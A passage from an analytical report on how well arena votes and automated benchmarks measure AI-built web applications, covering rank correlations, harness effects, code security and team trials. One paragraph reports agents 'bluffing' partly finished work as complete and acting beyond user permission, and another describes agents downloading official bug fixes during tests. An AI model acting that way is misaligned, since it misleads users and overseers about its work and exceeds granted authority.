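GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the models whose rankings differ. It came second in WebCraftBench but was outside the top ten in Code Arena's standings for 31 August to 6 September, which IT之家 published. Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max were all in the top ten, so GPT-5.6 Sol was at best fourth among the 17 models. The harness probably doesn't explain the difference, because the model ran in Codex for both rankings. WebCraftBench's judge gave it the highest score for looks, so it didn't lose votes for pages that the judge found ugly. Voters may have different taste from the judge, or they may have cared more about something other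 than looks.

### Why 0.89 is easier to reach than it seems

The 17 models differ widely in ability, which raises the correlation. Liu and colleagues point out that the two rankings broadly agree on four groups of models: places 1 to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 14, and 15 to 17. If two rankings agreed exactly on these groups but ordered the models within each group at random, the squared differences in rank would add up to 54 on average, for a correlation of 0.93. The measured correlation is lower, at 0.89, so it is good evidence that the rankings agree on the groups but no evidence that they agree on the order within a group.

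The list also includes several generations of the same model families, and in WebCraftBench the newer generation always scored higher than the older one. Almost any reasonable test would rank Claude Opus 5 above Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3 above Kimi K2.7 Code, and every easy pair like this increases the agreement between two rankings.

The two evaluations also use similar requests, because WebCraftBench took its requests from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. Of the 369 requests, 106 are for entertainment and 37 are for scientific demonstrations. Only 33 are for office software, so the correlation might be lower for a team that builds it.

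Both evaluations also give a lot of weight to appearance. Looks make up a third of the WebCraftBench score, and visual requirements, such as a requested colour scheme, make up another ninth, for a total of 44%. Arena voters see a page's appearance before anything else, so some of the agreement could come from both evaluations rewarding attractive pages.

Differences in how the models were run probably also lower the correlation. Fifteen of the models ran in Claude Code for WebCraftBench and in Arena's own harness for Code Arena, and some had different reasoning settings.

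Tencent also has a stake in the result, because its own Hy4 preview was among the models ranked. Hy4 preview came fifth, which shows no clear sign of favouritism, since it was fourth or fifth among the same models in Code Arena's early September standings. But Tencent has not released the requests or the code, so outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation.

### Which models are good at what?

The overall ranking combines quite different strengths. The table shows the top six models and the last-place model. The last column is the average share of functional, content and visual requirements that each model's applications met.

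| Overall place | Model | Looks | Usability | Requirements met |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5 | 53.5 | 69.6 | 96.1% |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.1 | 64.7 | 94.6% |
| 3 | Qwen3.8 Max | 49.1 | 66.0 | 96.6% |
| 4 | Kimi K3 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 97.2% |
| 5 | Hy4 preview | 47.1 | 66.0 | 96.8% |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 97.2% |
| 17 | MiniMax M3 | 41.4 | 52.3 | 88.5% |
| | Average of all 17 | 43.6 | 60.1 | 94.2% |

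GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first for looks but sixth for usability. Claude Opus 5 leads in usability, and Kimi K3 meets the most requirements, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. MiniMax M3's pages look about average, but they are the least usable and meet the fewest requirements.

The models differ by up to 26.8 points in looks but by only 10.4 in functional requirements, so looks would have had the most influence on a ranking based on a plain average. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues subtracted the 17-model average from each score and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the models differ. A lead of one standard deviation then counts equally in looks and usability, though the number of points differs.

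Some of these strengths depend on which model is judging. When Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, Claude Opus 5 came first for all three kinds of requirement, and Kimi K3 ranked between third and sixth. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in looks grew from 5.6 points to 10.8, so it is more reliable than Kimi K3's lead in meeting requirements.

### A comparison with a test of function

Vibe Code Bench provides a more independent comparison. Models build applications from product specifications instead of arena requests, and a browser agent tests the applications by carrying out tasks in them. Appearance earns no points. Vals AI had results for 53 models on 3 December 2026. Sixteen of these models also appear in the Code Arena scores that IT之家 published for 16 to 22 November, which cover the top ten and selected lower-ranked Chinese models. The table gives each model's rank among these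 16 in brackets.

| Model | Code Arena | Vibe Code Bench | Squared difference in place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1824 (1) | 83.5% (1) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1819 (2) | 78.5% (6) | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1772 (3) | 80.9% (2) | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1769 (4) | 75.8% (8) | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1766 (5) | 78.6% (5) | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1765 (6) | 80.2% (3) | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1764 (7) | 77.5% (7) | 0 |
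| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1754 (8) | 79.5% (4) | 16 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1751 (9) | 74.1% (11) | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1743 (10) | 75.1% (9) | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1683 (11) | 71.5% (12) | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (September version) | 1674 (12) | 64.2% (15) | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1659 (13) | 68.5% (14) | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 1658 (14) | 74.6% (10) | 16 |
| Hy4 | 1650 (15) | 68.9% (13) | 4 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1638 (16) | 56.6% (16) | 0 |

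The squared differences add up to 94, so the correlation is 1 − 564/4080 = 0.86. This is almost as high as WebCraftBench's 0.89, even though Vibe Code Bench doesn't score appearance. A shared preference for attractive pages therefore can't be the only reason that arena scores correlate with automated test results.

But the agreement comes mainly from comparing models that are far apart. Counting the pairs of models that have the same order in both rankings makes this clearer:

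| Models compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arena's top ten | 0.64 | 33 of 45 (73%) |
| The six lower models | 0.31 | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| A top-ten model with a lower one | – | 59 of 60 (98%) |
| All 16 | 0.86 | 101 of 120 (84%) |

Models in the arena's top ten almost always do better on Vibe Code Bench than the six ranked below them. The only exception is that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores slightly higher than Qwen4 Max. Within the top ten, the arena and the benchmark disagree on the order of about one pair in four, compared with the one in two expected by chance.

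The correlation of 0.64 for the top ten is also uncertain, because with only ten models the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.9. A week later, three of the ten had changed places in Code Arena, but the correlation was still 0.64.

The two rankings are bound to disagree somewhat about the order of the leading models because their scores are so close. The top ten were within 81 arena points, so the first model would be expected to win only about 61% of decided votes against the tenth. On Vibe Code Bench, the same models were within 9.5 percentage points, about twice the standard error of a leading model's score in March. Chance could change much of the order even if both tests measured exactly the same ability.

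The tests also require different skills. Vibe Code Bench includes databases, login and sometimes payments, which a page in the frontend arena may not need. All its models run in OpenHands, while Code Arena mostly uses its own harness. Claude Opus 5.5 practically ties for first place in the arena but ranks sixth of these 16 models on the benchmark. It could be better at frontend work than at connecting a database, or its pages could simply look better.

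### How much can a handful of models prove?

The other comparisons involve far fewer models. JoyFrontBench is the most relevant because it measures how often every essential task works in the same application. Among its five models, Kimi K3 scored 1674 points in the early-September arena standings, Qwen3.8 Max scored 1670 and GLM-5.3 scored 1609. GPT-5.6 Sol must have scored no more than 1625, the tenth-place score.

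Qiao and colleagues' JoyFrontBench results with the OpenHands harness fit these scores, with Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.3 well behind. With the OpenCode harness, however, GLM-5.3 succeeded more often than Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 led it by 65 points in the arena and would be expected to win 59% of votes against it.

JoyFrontBench's model rankings change substantially with the harness. The rank correlation between its OpenHands and OpenCode results is only 0.30 for the five models. An arena ranking could therefore match one of these orders perfectly and the other poorly, even though it would be an equally good measure of the models in both comparisons.

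Even a high correlation would be weak evidence with so few models. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and eight of those rankings have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any given ranking, so two unrelated tests would produce rankings this similar about 7% of the time. With 17 models, a correlation of 0.8 would almost never arise by chance.

The design-matching benchmark VISTA shares even fewer models with the published arena scores, only two. Claude Fable 5 had 1654 points on Arena's leaderboard of 19 June, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 1567 on the one from 5 June. The *VISTA Leaderboard* puts them in the same order, with scores of 0.274 and 0.246. With only two models, unrelated tests would agree on the order half the time. The Opus 4.7 result also came from outside VISTA's team, who could not verify it with their corrected scoring program.

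Arena's Coding Index, which draws on users' working sessions with coding agents, agrees closely with the frontend votes. For the ten models that led the frontend leaderboard, the index scores published on 22 November have a rank correlation of 0.94 with the votes, compared with 0.64 for Vibe Code Bench. But the index is not independent evidence that the applications work, because both rankings depend on people using the same site and one part of the index measures how often users praise or complain about an agent. When Arena ranks the models by task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

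### Choosing between two pages

A higher-scoring model can still build the worse of two pages. If the arena's first and tenth models both build a budget dashboard, the tenth model's version should win about 39% of decided votes. The ranking helps people choose which model to try first, but someone who has both dashboards will learn more from using them than from the ranking.

Which of two pages looks better is also a weak guide to which is easier to use. WebCraftBench shows that the link is stronger for model averages than for single applications. Across its 17 models, average looks and average usability have a correlation of 0.85, calculated from scores rather than ranks. In 115 of the 136 pairs of models (85%), the model with the better-looking applications also had the more usable ones.

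Across individual applications, the correlation between looks and usability is only 0.36. If both scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the better-looking of two randomly chosen applications is also the more usable one about 62% of the time. The correlation between looks and meeting requirements is similarly weak, at 0.32.

Averages hide these mismatches. One model may build a beautiful dashboard that loses data and a plain one that works, but such differences largely cancel out over 369 requests. The average then mostly reflects the model's general ability, which helps with both looks and function. A company choosing a model for hundreds of pages can therefore learn something from how good its pages look on average, but a single page may look good and still not work.

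Liu and colleagues also tested how well their scores predict which of two applications people prefer. They sampled 200 votes from Tencent's internal arena, separately from the 369 requests, and 197 had a valid pair of applications. WebCraftBench gave the preferred application the higher score in 168 of the 197 cases (85.3%).

The rate depended on how close the scores were. The gaps below use the standardised units described earlier, calculated across this experiment's applications.

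| Gap between the two overall scores | Pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

Agreement was lowest in the closest group, which contained 65 pairs, a third of the total. The margin of error for that group is about ±11 points.

The overall rate of 85.3% probably overstates the agreement with ordinary arena votes, because the benchmark was compared with reviewed votes. Six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected those they considered irresponsible, and two more people checked a random fifth. By comparison, Gemini 3 Flash predicted 69.1% of the votes in Chi and colleagues' much larger sample from the public Code Arena. That sample excluded cases where a site failed to build, which are easy to predict.

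### The Sudoku game that crashed

Among the 50 pairs with the widest gaps, WebCraftBench's result differed from the human vote only once, on a pair of Sudoku games. The voter chose the game with a polished, coherent page, though it crashed when the player entered the main game. WebCraftBench ranked the other game higher, which looked sparser but had a working puzzle.

The vote doesn't show whether the voter saw the crash. The voter may have chosen the first page because it looked better, without starting the game, or may have seen the crash but valued the design more than the working puzzle and thought the fault could be repaired.

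One such case in 50 is not a reliable estimate of how often voters choose a broken application. WebCraftBench adds looks and function together, so a beautiful page that fails and a plain page that works can get similar scores, and many of these conflicts would then be among the close pairs. Of the 29 disagreements between people and the benchmark, 24 had a score gap of less than 0.5, but Liu and colleagues describe only the Sudoku case in detail.

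### What a score can reveal about one application

Even a top arena score doesn't guarantee that a model's applications will deploy. Claude Opus 5 came first overall in WebCraftBench and, in early September, had the highest arena score of the benchmark's 17 models. But nine of its 369 applications could not be deployed because of missing files, deployment errors or incorrect settings.

Among applications that open, even a low failure rate per requirement can leave many with at least one fault. The average model in WebCraftBench met 93.7% of the functional requirements, and each request had about seven. If faults were independent, about 63% of applications would meet all seven. The real share is probably higher because faults tend to cluster.

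The same model's results also vary between attempts. Kimi K3 was fifth in Code Arena in early September, but when it attempted JoyFrontBench problems repeatedly in OpenHands, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about two thirds of the problems. Its single arena score can't distinguish the attempts that worked from those that didn't.

A given lead in arena points also does not correspond to a fixed difference in working applications. On 12 February 2026, Arena scored OpenAI's best model at 1473 (±16) and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at 1449 (±16). At those scores, the OpenAI model would be expected to win 53% of votes between the two. In early 2026, on the benchmark that Replit uses to test its app builder, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 built fully correct applications on the first try 42% of the time, while none of the four open-weight models tested exceeded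 12%. The best open-weight model in the arena may not have been one of those four, but the comparison suggests that models with nearly equal arena scores can differ greatly in how often they build an application that works from start to finish.

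## What do arenas and end-to-end tests leave out of build quality?

The budget dashboard may show the right totals and still have the expenses the next morning, but have other problems. A vote between two new pages reveals little about these, and most end-to-end tests check only the tasks in the original request. A blind colleague may be unable to use the dashboard with a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud. The page may load slowly, run off the edge of a phone screen, or let an attacker run code in other people's browsers. The code may also be hard to change, so that adding a savings goal next month breaks other features.

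### Scoring what voters rarely check

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoderBench*, scored web pages on 24 measures, in nine groups. Twelve models each built a page in plain HTML for 1,572 real requests to an online service. Programs calculate some of the scores, and judge models give the others. Several measures concern qualities that a voter would rarely test:

| Quality | How WebCoderBench scores it | A fault it could miss |
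|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Google's Lighthouse tool runs 11 checks, such as whether form fields have labels and text stands out from its background | A label that makes no sense |
| Speed | Lighthouse measures how soon the content appears and the page responds | Slowness once the table holds 5,000 expenses |
| Small screens | A program opens the page on a simulated iPhone and deducts a point for every pixel of sideways overflow | Buttons too small to tap |
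| Maintainability | Lighthouse looks for unused code, and a program counts comments | Confusing structure |

Some of these measures are crude. A page with no comments gets 60 points out of 100 for comments, and adding comments raises the score whether or not they help anyone understand the code.

To combine the measures, the researchers asked people at a partner company to rank the nine groups by importance. They kept only the responses that took more than two minutes, which left 141 of 899. Each first place earned a group 8 points, each second place 7, and so on down to 0. Each group's weight was its share of all the points.

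Providing the requested functions got the most weight, 13.8%, compared with 11.1% if all the weights had been equal. Speed got 11.5%, accessibility (which here includes small screens and browser support) 9.9%, and maintainability 9.6%. General visual quality got the least, 9.0%, although following the visual style in the request got another 9.7%.

People may say they value speed but still vote for the prettier page. The survey's 141 respondents didn't compare actual pages, and only two of them were designers, both of whom put visual quality first.

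### Do attractive pages have better hidden qualities?

WebCoderBench's results suggest that how good a model's web apps look is a poor guide to their quality in other respects. The table shows how many standard deviations six of the models were from the average. These figures are the published scores divided by the survey weights.

| Model | Visual quality | Speed | Accessibility | Maintainability |
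|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.5 | +0.26 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5-Codex | +0.26 | −0.19 | +0.18 | −0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| GPT-5 | +0.15 | +0.11 | −0.21 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.11 | −0.20 | +0.03 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −0.18 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.16 |

GLM-4.5 and GPT-5-Codex tied on visual appearance, but their maintainability scores differed widely, mainly because GPT-5-Codex wrote few comments. GPT-5 came first overall but had the lowest accessibility score of the 12 models. Its lead came largely from its score for meeting the requirements, and another GPT-5 model judged whether it met them by reading the code.

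Across all 12 models, visual quality had a rank correlation of −0.01 with speed, 0.08 with maintainability and 0.26 with accessibility. With so few models, none of these is clearly different from zero. The models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's leaders, but they give no reason to expect the model that makes the best-looking pages to make fast or accessible ones.

Some features that win votes may slow a page down. WebCoderBench also tested two commercial agents, Manus and MiniMax Agent, on 165 of its requests. Both scored below average for speed and accessibility, which the researchers attribute to complex pages and material loaded from other sites. On Design Arena, GLM-5.2 won more often when it used outside libraries, and a voter with a fast connection might not notice the delay they cause.

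### Security faults that look like working code

WebCoderBench says little about security. One of its measures checks for a secure connection and for libraries with known weaknesses, but many faults are in the code that the model writes itself. Suppose the dashboard lets several people share a budget and add notes to expenses. There are two ways to display a note:

```js
cell.innerHTML = note;     // the browser treats the note as HTML
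cell.textContent = note;   // the browser shows the note as plain text
```

Both lines give the same result for a note like "March rent", but the first line lets an attacker write a note containing code that runs in the browser of everyone who opens the budget. Voters and testers who enter only ordinary notes will not see the difference.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for security faults in real projects, using almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions shared by open-source developers. The program Semgrep searched the code for unsafe patterns before and after each commit (a saved set of changes to the project). When agents had written more than 99% of the committed code, it contained about 3.8 times as many new security findings per line as code people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code people and agents wrote together.

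These findings are warnings from a program, and some may be harmless. The developers also chose when to leave the coding to an agent. They may have done so more often for quick prototypes, or reviewed the results less carefully, so the agents may not be responsible for the whole difference. The data cover all kinds of software and give no separate figure for frontend code.

### Changing and repairing an existing site

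Most professional work starts from existing code. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) has 326 tasks for building a new site, 600 for editing one and 600 for repairing one. In an editing task, the model might add a shopping cart or a sortable table. For the repair tasks, a language model planted faults such as overlapping text or a disabled button in working sites. The model under test then received the faulty code and a vague description of the problem.

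Each task has a checklist, and its score is the harmonic mean of the item scores, so one bad result counts heavily. If three items score 100%, 100% and 10%, the harmonic mean is 25%, compared with an ordinary average of 70%.

The first three columns below each average three scores. The last column shows one of the three repair scores separately.

| Model | Building | Editing | Repair | Repairing the cause of the fault |
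|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 66.6 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.6 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 59.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2 | 25.6 | 47.7 | 27.3 |

Qwen3-VL was 19 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 when building a site and 41 points behind when editing one. A test that only covers building new pages would greatly understate the gap for a team editing an existing site. Claude led in building, but Gemini led in repair.

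The overall repair scores overstate how good the repairs were because they include credit for keeping the site's controls working, and nine of the 11 kinds of fault hardly affect the controls. The last column is a better measure of the repairs. Even Gemini 3 Pro often missed the cause, and unrepaired faults made up 49% of its errors. For the commercial models, another 8% to 12% of errors were new faults that the repair introduced.

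Models did worst at repairing semantic errors, such as a heading that has become an ordinary block of text. The page can look almost the same, but a screen reader no longer announces the text as a heading. Missing attributes, such as picture descriptions for blind users, were also among the three kinds of fault that were hardest to repair. So the faults that matter most to disabled users are hard for voters to see and for models to repair.

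Claude's edits were about three times as long as those of the Gemini models but only modestly better, which gives reviewers more to read. In a separate test on 180 tasks, models usually scored lowest with the popular Vue framework. They did best with plain HTML when building and editing, but this advantage shrank or disappeared for repair.

Claude Opus 4.5 was both a contestant and the judge, which could have favoured it, though the scores it gave correlated with people's at 0.93 to 0.96 on a sample of 200. A larger limitation is that the models tested are several generations behind the current leaders. They also had to answer with a patch (a list of changes to the code), whereas a current coding agent can open the repaired page and try again.

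### Ten requests in a row

People often ask for one change after another, and a model can break an old feature while adding a new one. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FronTalk*, tested this with 100 conversations of ten requests each. A language model played the user and adapted each request to the current page. A browser agent then checked the features against 3,676 test cases. The researchers measured how much working functionality disappeared along the way:

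```text
forgetting rate = 1 − (tests of earlier features that pass at the end)
                      / (tests that passed when those features were new)
```

If the dashboard passes 40 tests as the model adds features but only 32 of them at the end, the forgetting rate is 20%. Wu and colleagues also gave each model all ten requests at once for comparison.

| Model | Tests passed, all requests at once | Tests passed, ten separate requests | Forgetting rate |
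|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.5% | 45.5% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% | 75.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.4% | 56.0% | 21.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 points when given a single long request but lost by almost 30 over a conversation. Claude generally performed poorly in long conversations, so forgetting explains only part of its drop. These are old models, and the newest ones may forget much less. Still, the reversal shows that a ranking based on first deliveries can fail to predict which model is better at follow-up work.

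Forgetting typically happened when two requests concerned the same part of the page, such as two buttons in one section. The model replaced the first button with the second instead of keeping both. Repeating all the earlier requests at every turn cut GPT-4o's forgetting rate from 21.4% to 6.3%. Having a browser agent check every earlier request, then rewriting the page using its criticism, cut the rate to 0.4%. When the agent checked only the newest request, the rate was 16.1%.

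The simulated user could also draw on a screenshot instead of writing. Qwen3-VL-30B passed 54.1% of tests with written requests and 39.1% with drawings, almost entirely because the drawings were poor. GPT-4o had made them, and only 76% of those checked matched the intended request. When Gemini 3 Flash made the drawings, 95% matched and Qwen passed 53.1% of tests. For two weaker models, better drawings closed only about half of the gap.

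Another experiment tested whether GPT-4o could find out what a vague user wanted. When the simulated user gave details only when asked directly, GPT-4o passed 23.9% of the tests, compared with 56.0% when the user explained each request in detail. An arena visitor with no particular page in mind may be happy with whatever the model guesses, but a team with definite needs has to correct every wrong guess.

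### How much generated code do developers keep?

Prepared tasks can't measure how much agent-written code gets committed in real projects. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Developers discarded most of the rest, and agents overwrote some of it themselves.

The share of code that survived was higher, 65.0%, when the agent wrote practically all the committed code. This could mean that the code was better or that the developers checked it less. Discarded code isn't necessarily bad either, since a developer may try three working dashboard layouts and keep only one. The share of code that survives is therefore a better measure of wasted effort than of quality.

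Users interrupted, corrected or complained to the agent in about half of all turns, yet a judge model scored 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Many sessions evidently reached a useful result only after several corrections, which a test of the first delivery doesn't measure. The scores may overstate success because they cover only sessions that the logging tool captured, which may exclude some that users abandoned.

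These developers chose to install the logging tool, so they may be more enthusiastic about agents than most developers. Like the security results, the figures don't separate frontend work from other work.

### Feedback from people doing their own work

The working sessions behind Arena's Coding Index come from Agent Mode. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the company launched it on 4 June 2026 and let users connect their own code repositories in August. The user works with one hidden model, sometimes over hundreds of turns, and there is no rival page to compare. Since 18 November, Arena has combined four signals from these sessions, with equal weight:

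| Signal | What Arena counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether the user finally approves or disapproves of the work | Faults that the user has not found yet |
| Praise or complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint | The opinions of users who say nothing |
| Steerability | Whether the reply after a correction satisfies the user | Mistakes that the user never corrects |
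| Bash reliability | How quickly the agent recovers after one of its own commands fails | Whether the finished page works |

Arena assigns models to tasks at random, so no model gets easier tasks on average. This lets Arena compare a model's results with the average for all models. It calls the difference the model's "net improvement". If users approved 60% of one model's tasks and the average across models was 50%, its net improvement on user approval would be 10 percentage points.

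Random assignment doesn't ensure that every user gives feedback. If people with a broken dashboard tend to close the page without pressing "disapprove", many of a model's failures will be missing from the count, which will most help the models that fail most often.

IT之家 published results from both leaderboards for 16 to 22 November, including these eight models:

| Model | Place for frontend work | Place in Agent Mode | Net improvement |
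|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 1 | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 19.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 7 | 13.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6 | 3 | 18.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 8 | 11 | 11.3% |
| Qwen4 Max | 9 | 18 | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 17 | 24 | 3.9% |
| Hy4 | 26 | 21 | 6.1% |

The rankings from the frontend arena and Agent Mode differ only by two swaps between neighbours, giving a rank correlation of 0.95. The gaps between models' scores differ more. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 practically tied in the frontend votes, but Fable led by eight percentage points in Agent Mode, where its own score had a margin of ±3.0. Part of that lead may come from Fable's reasoning setting, which was higher in Agent Mode than in the frontend arena.

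The Agent Mode ranking also covers much more than frontend work. In one week that Arena analysed, writing and debugging code made up only about 26% of tasks. The Coding Index is more relevant, but it also includes other kinds of programming. According to Arena, Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by 107 points on the index on 22 November, but by only 4 points on task completion, one of its four signals. If the index is a plain average of the four, Fable's average lead on the other three must be about 141 points.

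Users were therefore about equally likely to accept the finished work from either model. Fable's advantage came from some mix of earning more praise, responding better to corrections and recovering faster from failed commands. These can make working with a model more pleasant without improving the final page. Fable was also slower and more expensive, with a median time of one hour and a median cost of $33.11 per coding task, compared with 26 minutes and $8.60 for Opus.

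User approval is least informative when the agent has misled the user. Arena found that agents sometimes presented partly finished jobs as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the claim may press "approve", which raises the model's task-completion score. In October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index that counts these false claims, actions beyond what the user allowed, and statements wrongly attributed to the user.

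## How can a team test models on its own frontend work?

A team can have a few models repeat jobs it has already done. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this with its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the models by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it, except for basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually got those right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index.

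A small trial for frontend work could go like this:

1. Use public rankings to choose three or four models.
2. Take about 30 tasks from past work.
3. Write the mandatory criteria before any model starts.
4. Fix the harness, the reasoning setting and the limits on time and spending.
5. Run every task three times with each model.
6. Have a person carry out the main workflow in each application.
7. Have other people compare looks, without knowing which model made which page.
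8. Divide the total cost by the number of accepted applications.

### Choosing models and tasks

Arena scores are good enough for choosing a shortlist, but the order within the top ten is uncertain, so a much cheaper model from that group is worth including in the trial.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Good sources are bug reports and the checks a team already makes by hand before a release. If most of the team's work involves changing existing pages, most of the tasks should involve that too.

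When a team tests models on past work, the answer already exists, and an agent may find it. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, let agents use the web in early runs on public bug-fixing tasks, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. A team should likewise hide the answer by giving the agent a copy of the project from before the change, without the later history.

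### Writing the criteria first

Anthropic suggests a simple test of a task: two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a result. Everything they check should also be clear from the request. If the request for a budget dashboard says that entries must last and that amounts must be positive, the mandatory criteria could include these:

| Starting point | Action | Required result |
|---|---|---|
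| No expenses | Add 900 dollars for rent, close the page and open it again | One row, total 900 |
| One expense of 900 dollars | Enter −5 as a new expense | An error message, total still 900 |
| 1,000 dollars budgeted for rent | Move 100 dollars from rent to food | Both budgets and the chart change |

The team should write the criteria down early, because people who have already seen an attractive dashboard may excuse its faults. It also needs a reference solution, a working version that meets every criterion, to show that the task is possible. Qiao and colleagues also used their reference applications to find unclear specifications before they froze the criteria, which they kept hidden from the agents. If no model passes a task, the team should recheck it, since Anthropic finds that the problem is more often in the task than in the models.

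### How much does the harness matter?

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs and building software. Each pairing of model and harness had one attempt of up to 15 minutes at each task. The instructions were nearly identical, but each harness kept its own tools and way of managing context.

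| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by at most 8 points, and that difference could be due to chance. Token use differed about fortyfold, though this may be partly because the harnesses count tokens differently. The models ranked in the same order in all three harnesses, with Qwen first. These were not frontend tasks, and each was attempted only once, so the results can't separate the effect of the harness from ordinary variation.

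Liu and Han dealt with the second problem by also rerunning models in the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, on repairs to real software projects. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did simply running the same harness again. Changing the model changed 26%. (All three figures are medians.)

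The harness can still reverse the order of two models that are close in ability. On those 45 tasks, HY4-Preview solved an average of 25 in mini-SWE-agent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 20.5. In OpenCode, DeepSeek led by 27 to 22.5. Each average covers only two runs, so chance may have contributed. On the larger set of easier tasks, where the four models tested were further apart, their order was the same in every harness. JoyFrontBench's ranking of models on frontend work also changed with the harness.

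Larger differences between harnesses can have specific causes. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on the easier tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not continue replies that the length limit had cut off. Context management matters more when the model's context is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed only how one harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. With a context of about 20,000 tokens, these changes raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

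A team should test models in the harness it will use. If it is considering two harnesses, it should test each combination of model and harness separately. It should also check a few logs for cut-off replies before attributing a poor result to the model.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Three runs of a task are too few to rank two similar models on it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times on the same task, improving a machine-learning program. With only three runs of each, the weaker combination would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Scores on web applications also vary between runs. When *EvoWeb* repeated its full evaluation three times, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025, while the gap between the two models was 0.001.

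A team can calculate how many runs it needs before starting. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the expected size. This second figure is the trial's power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula. For independent runs that either pass or fail, it becomes:

```text
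runs per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. In JoyFrontBench, Qwen3.8 Max succeeded 57.62% of the time and GLM-5.3 succeeded 40.00% of the time. To detect a difference this large, a team needs 7.85 × (0.244 + 0.240) / 0.1762², or about 123 runs of each model.

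GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 55.71%, only 1.91 points below Qwen's. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, telling the two models apart would take about 10,560 runs of each. An average OpenHands run took 59 minutes, so this would take more than a year of continuous running per model.

### Repeated runs and shared tasks

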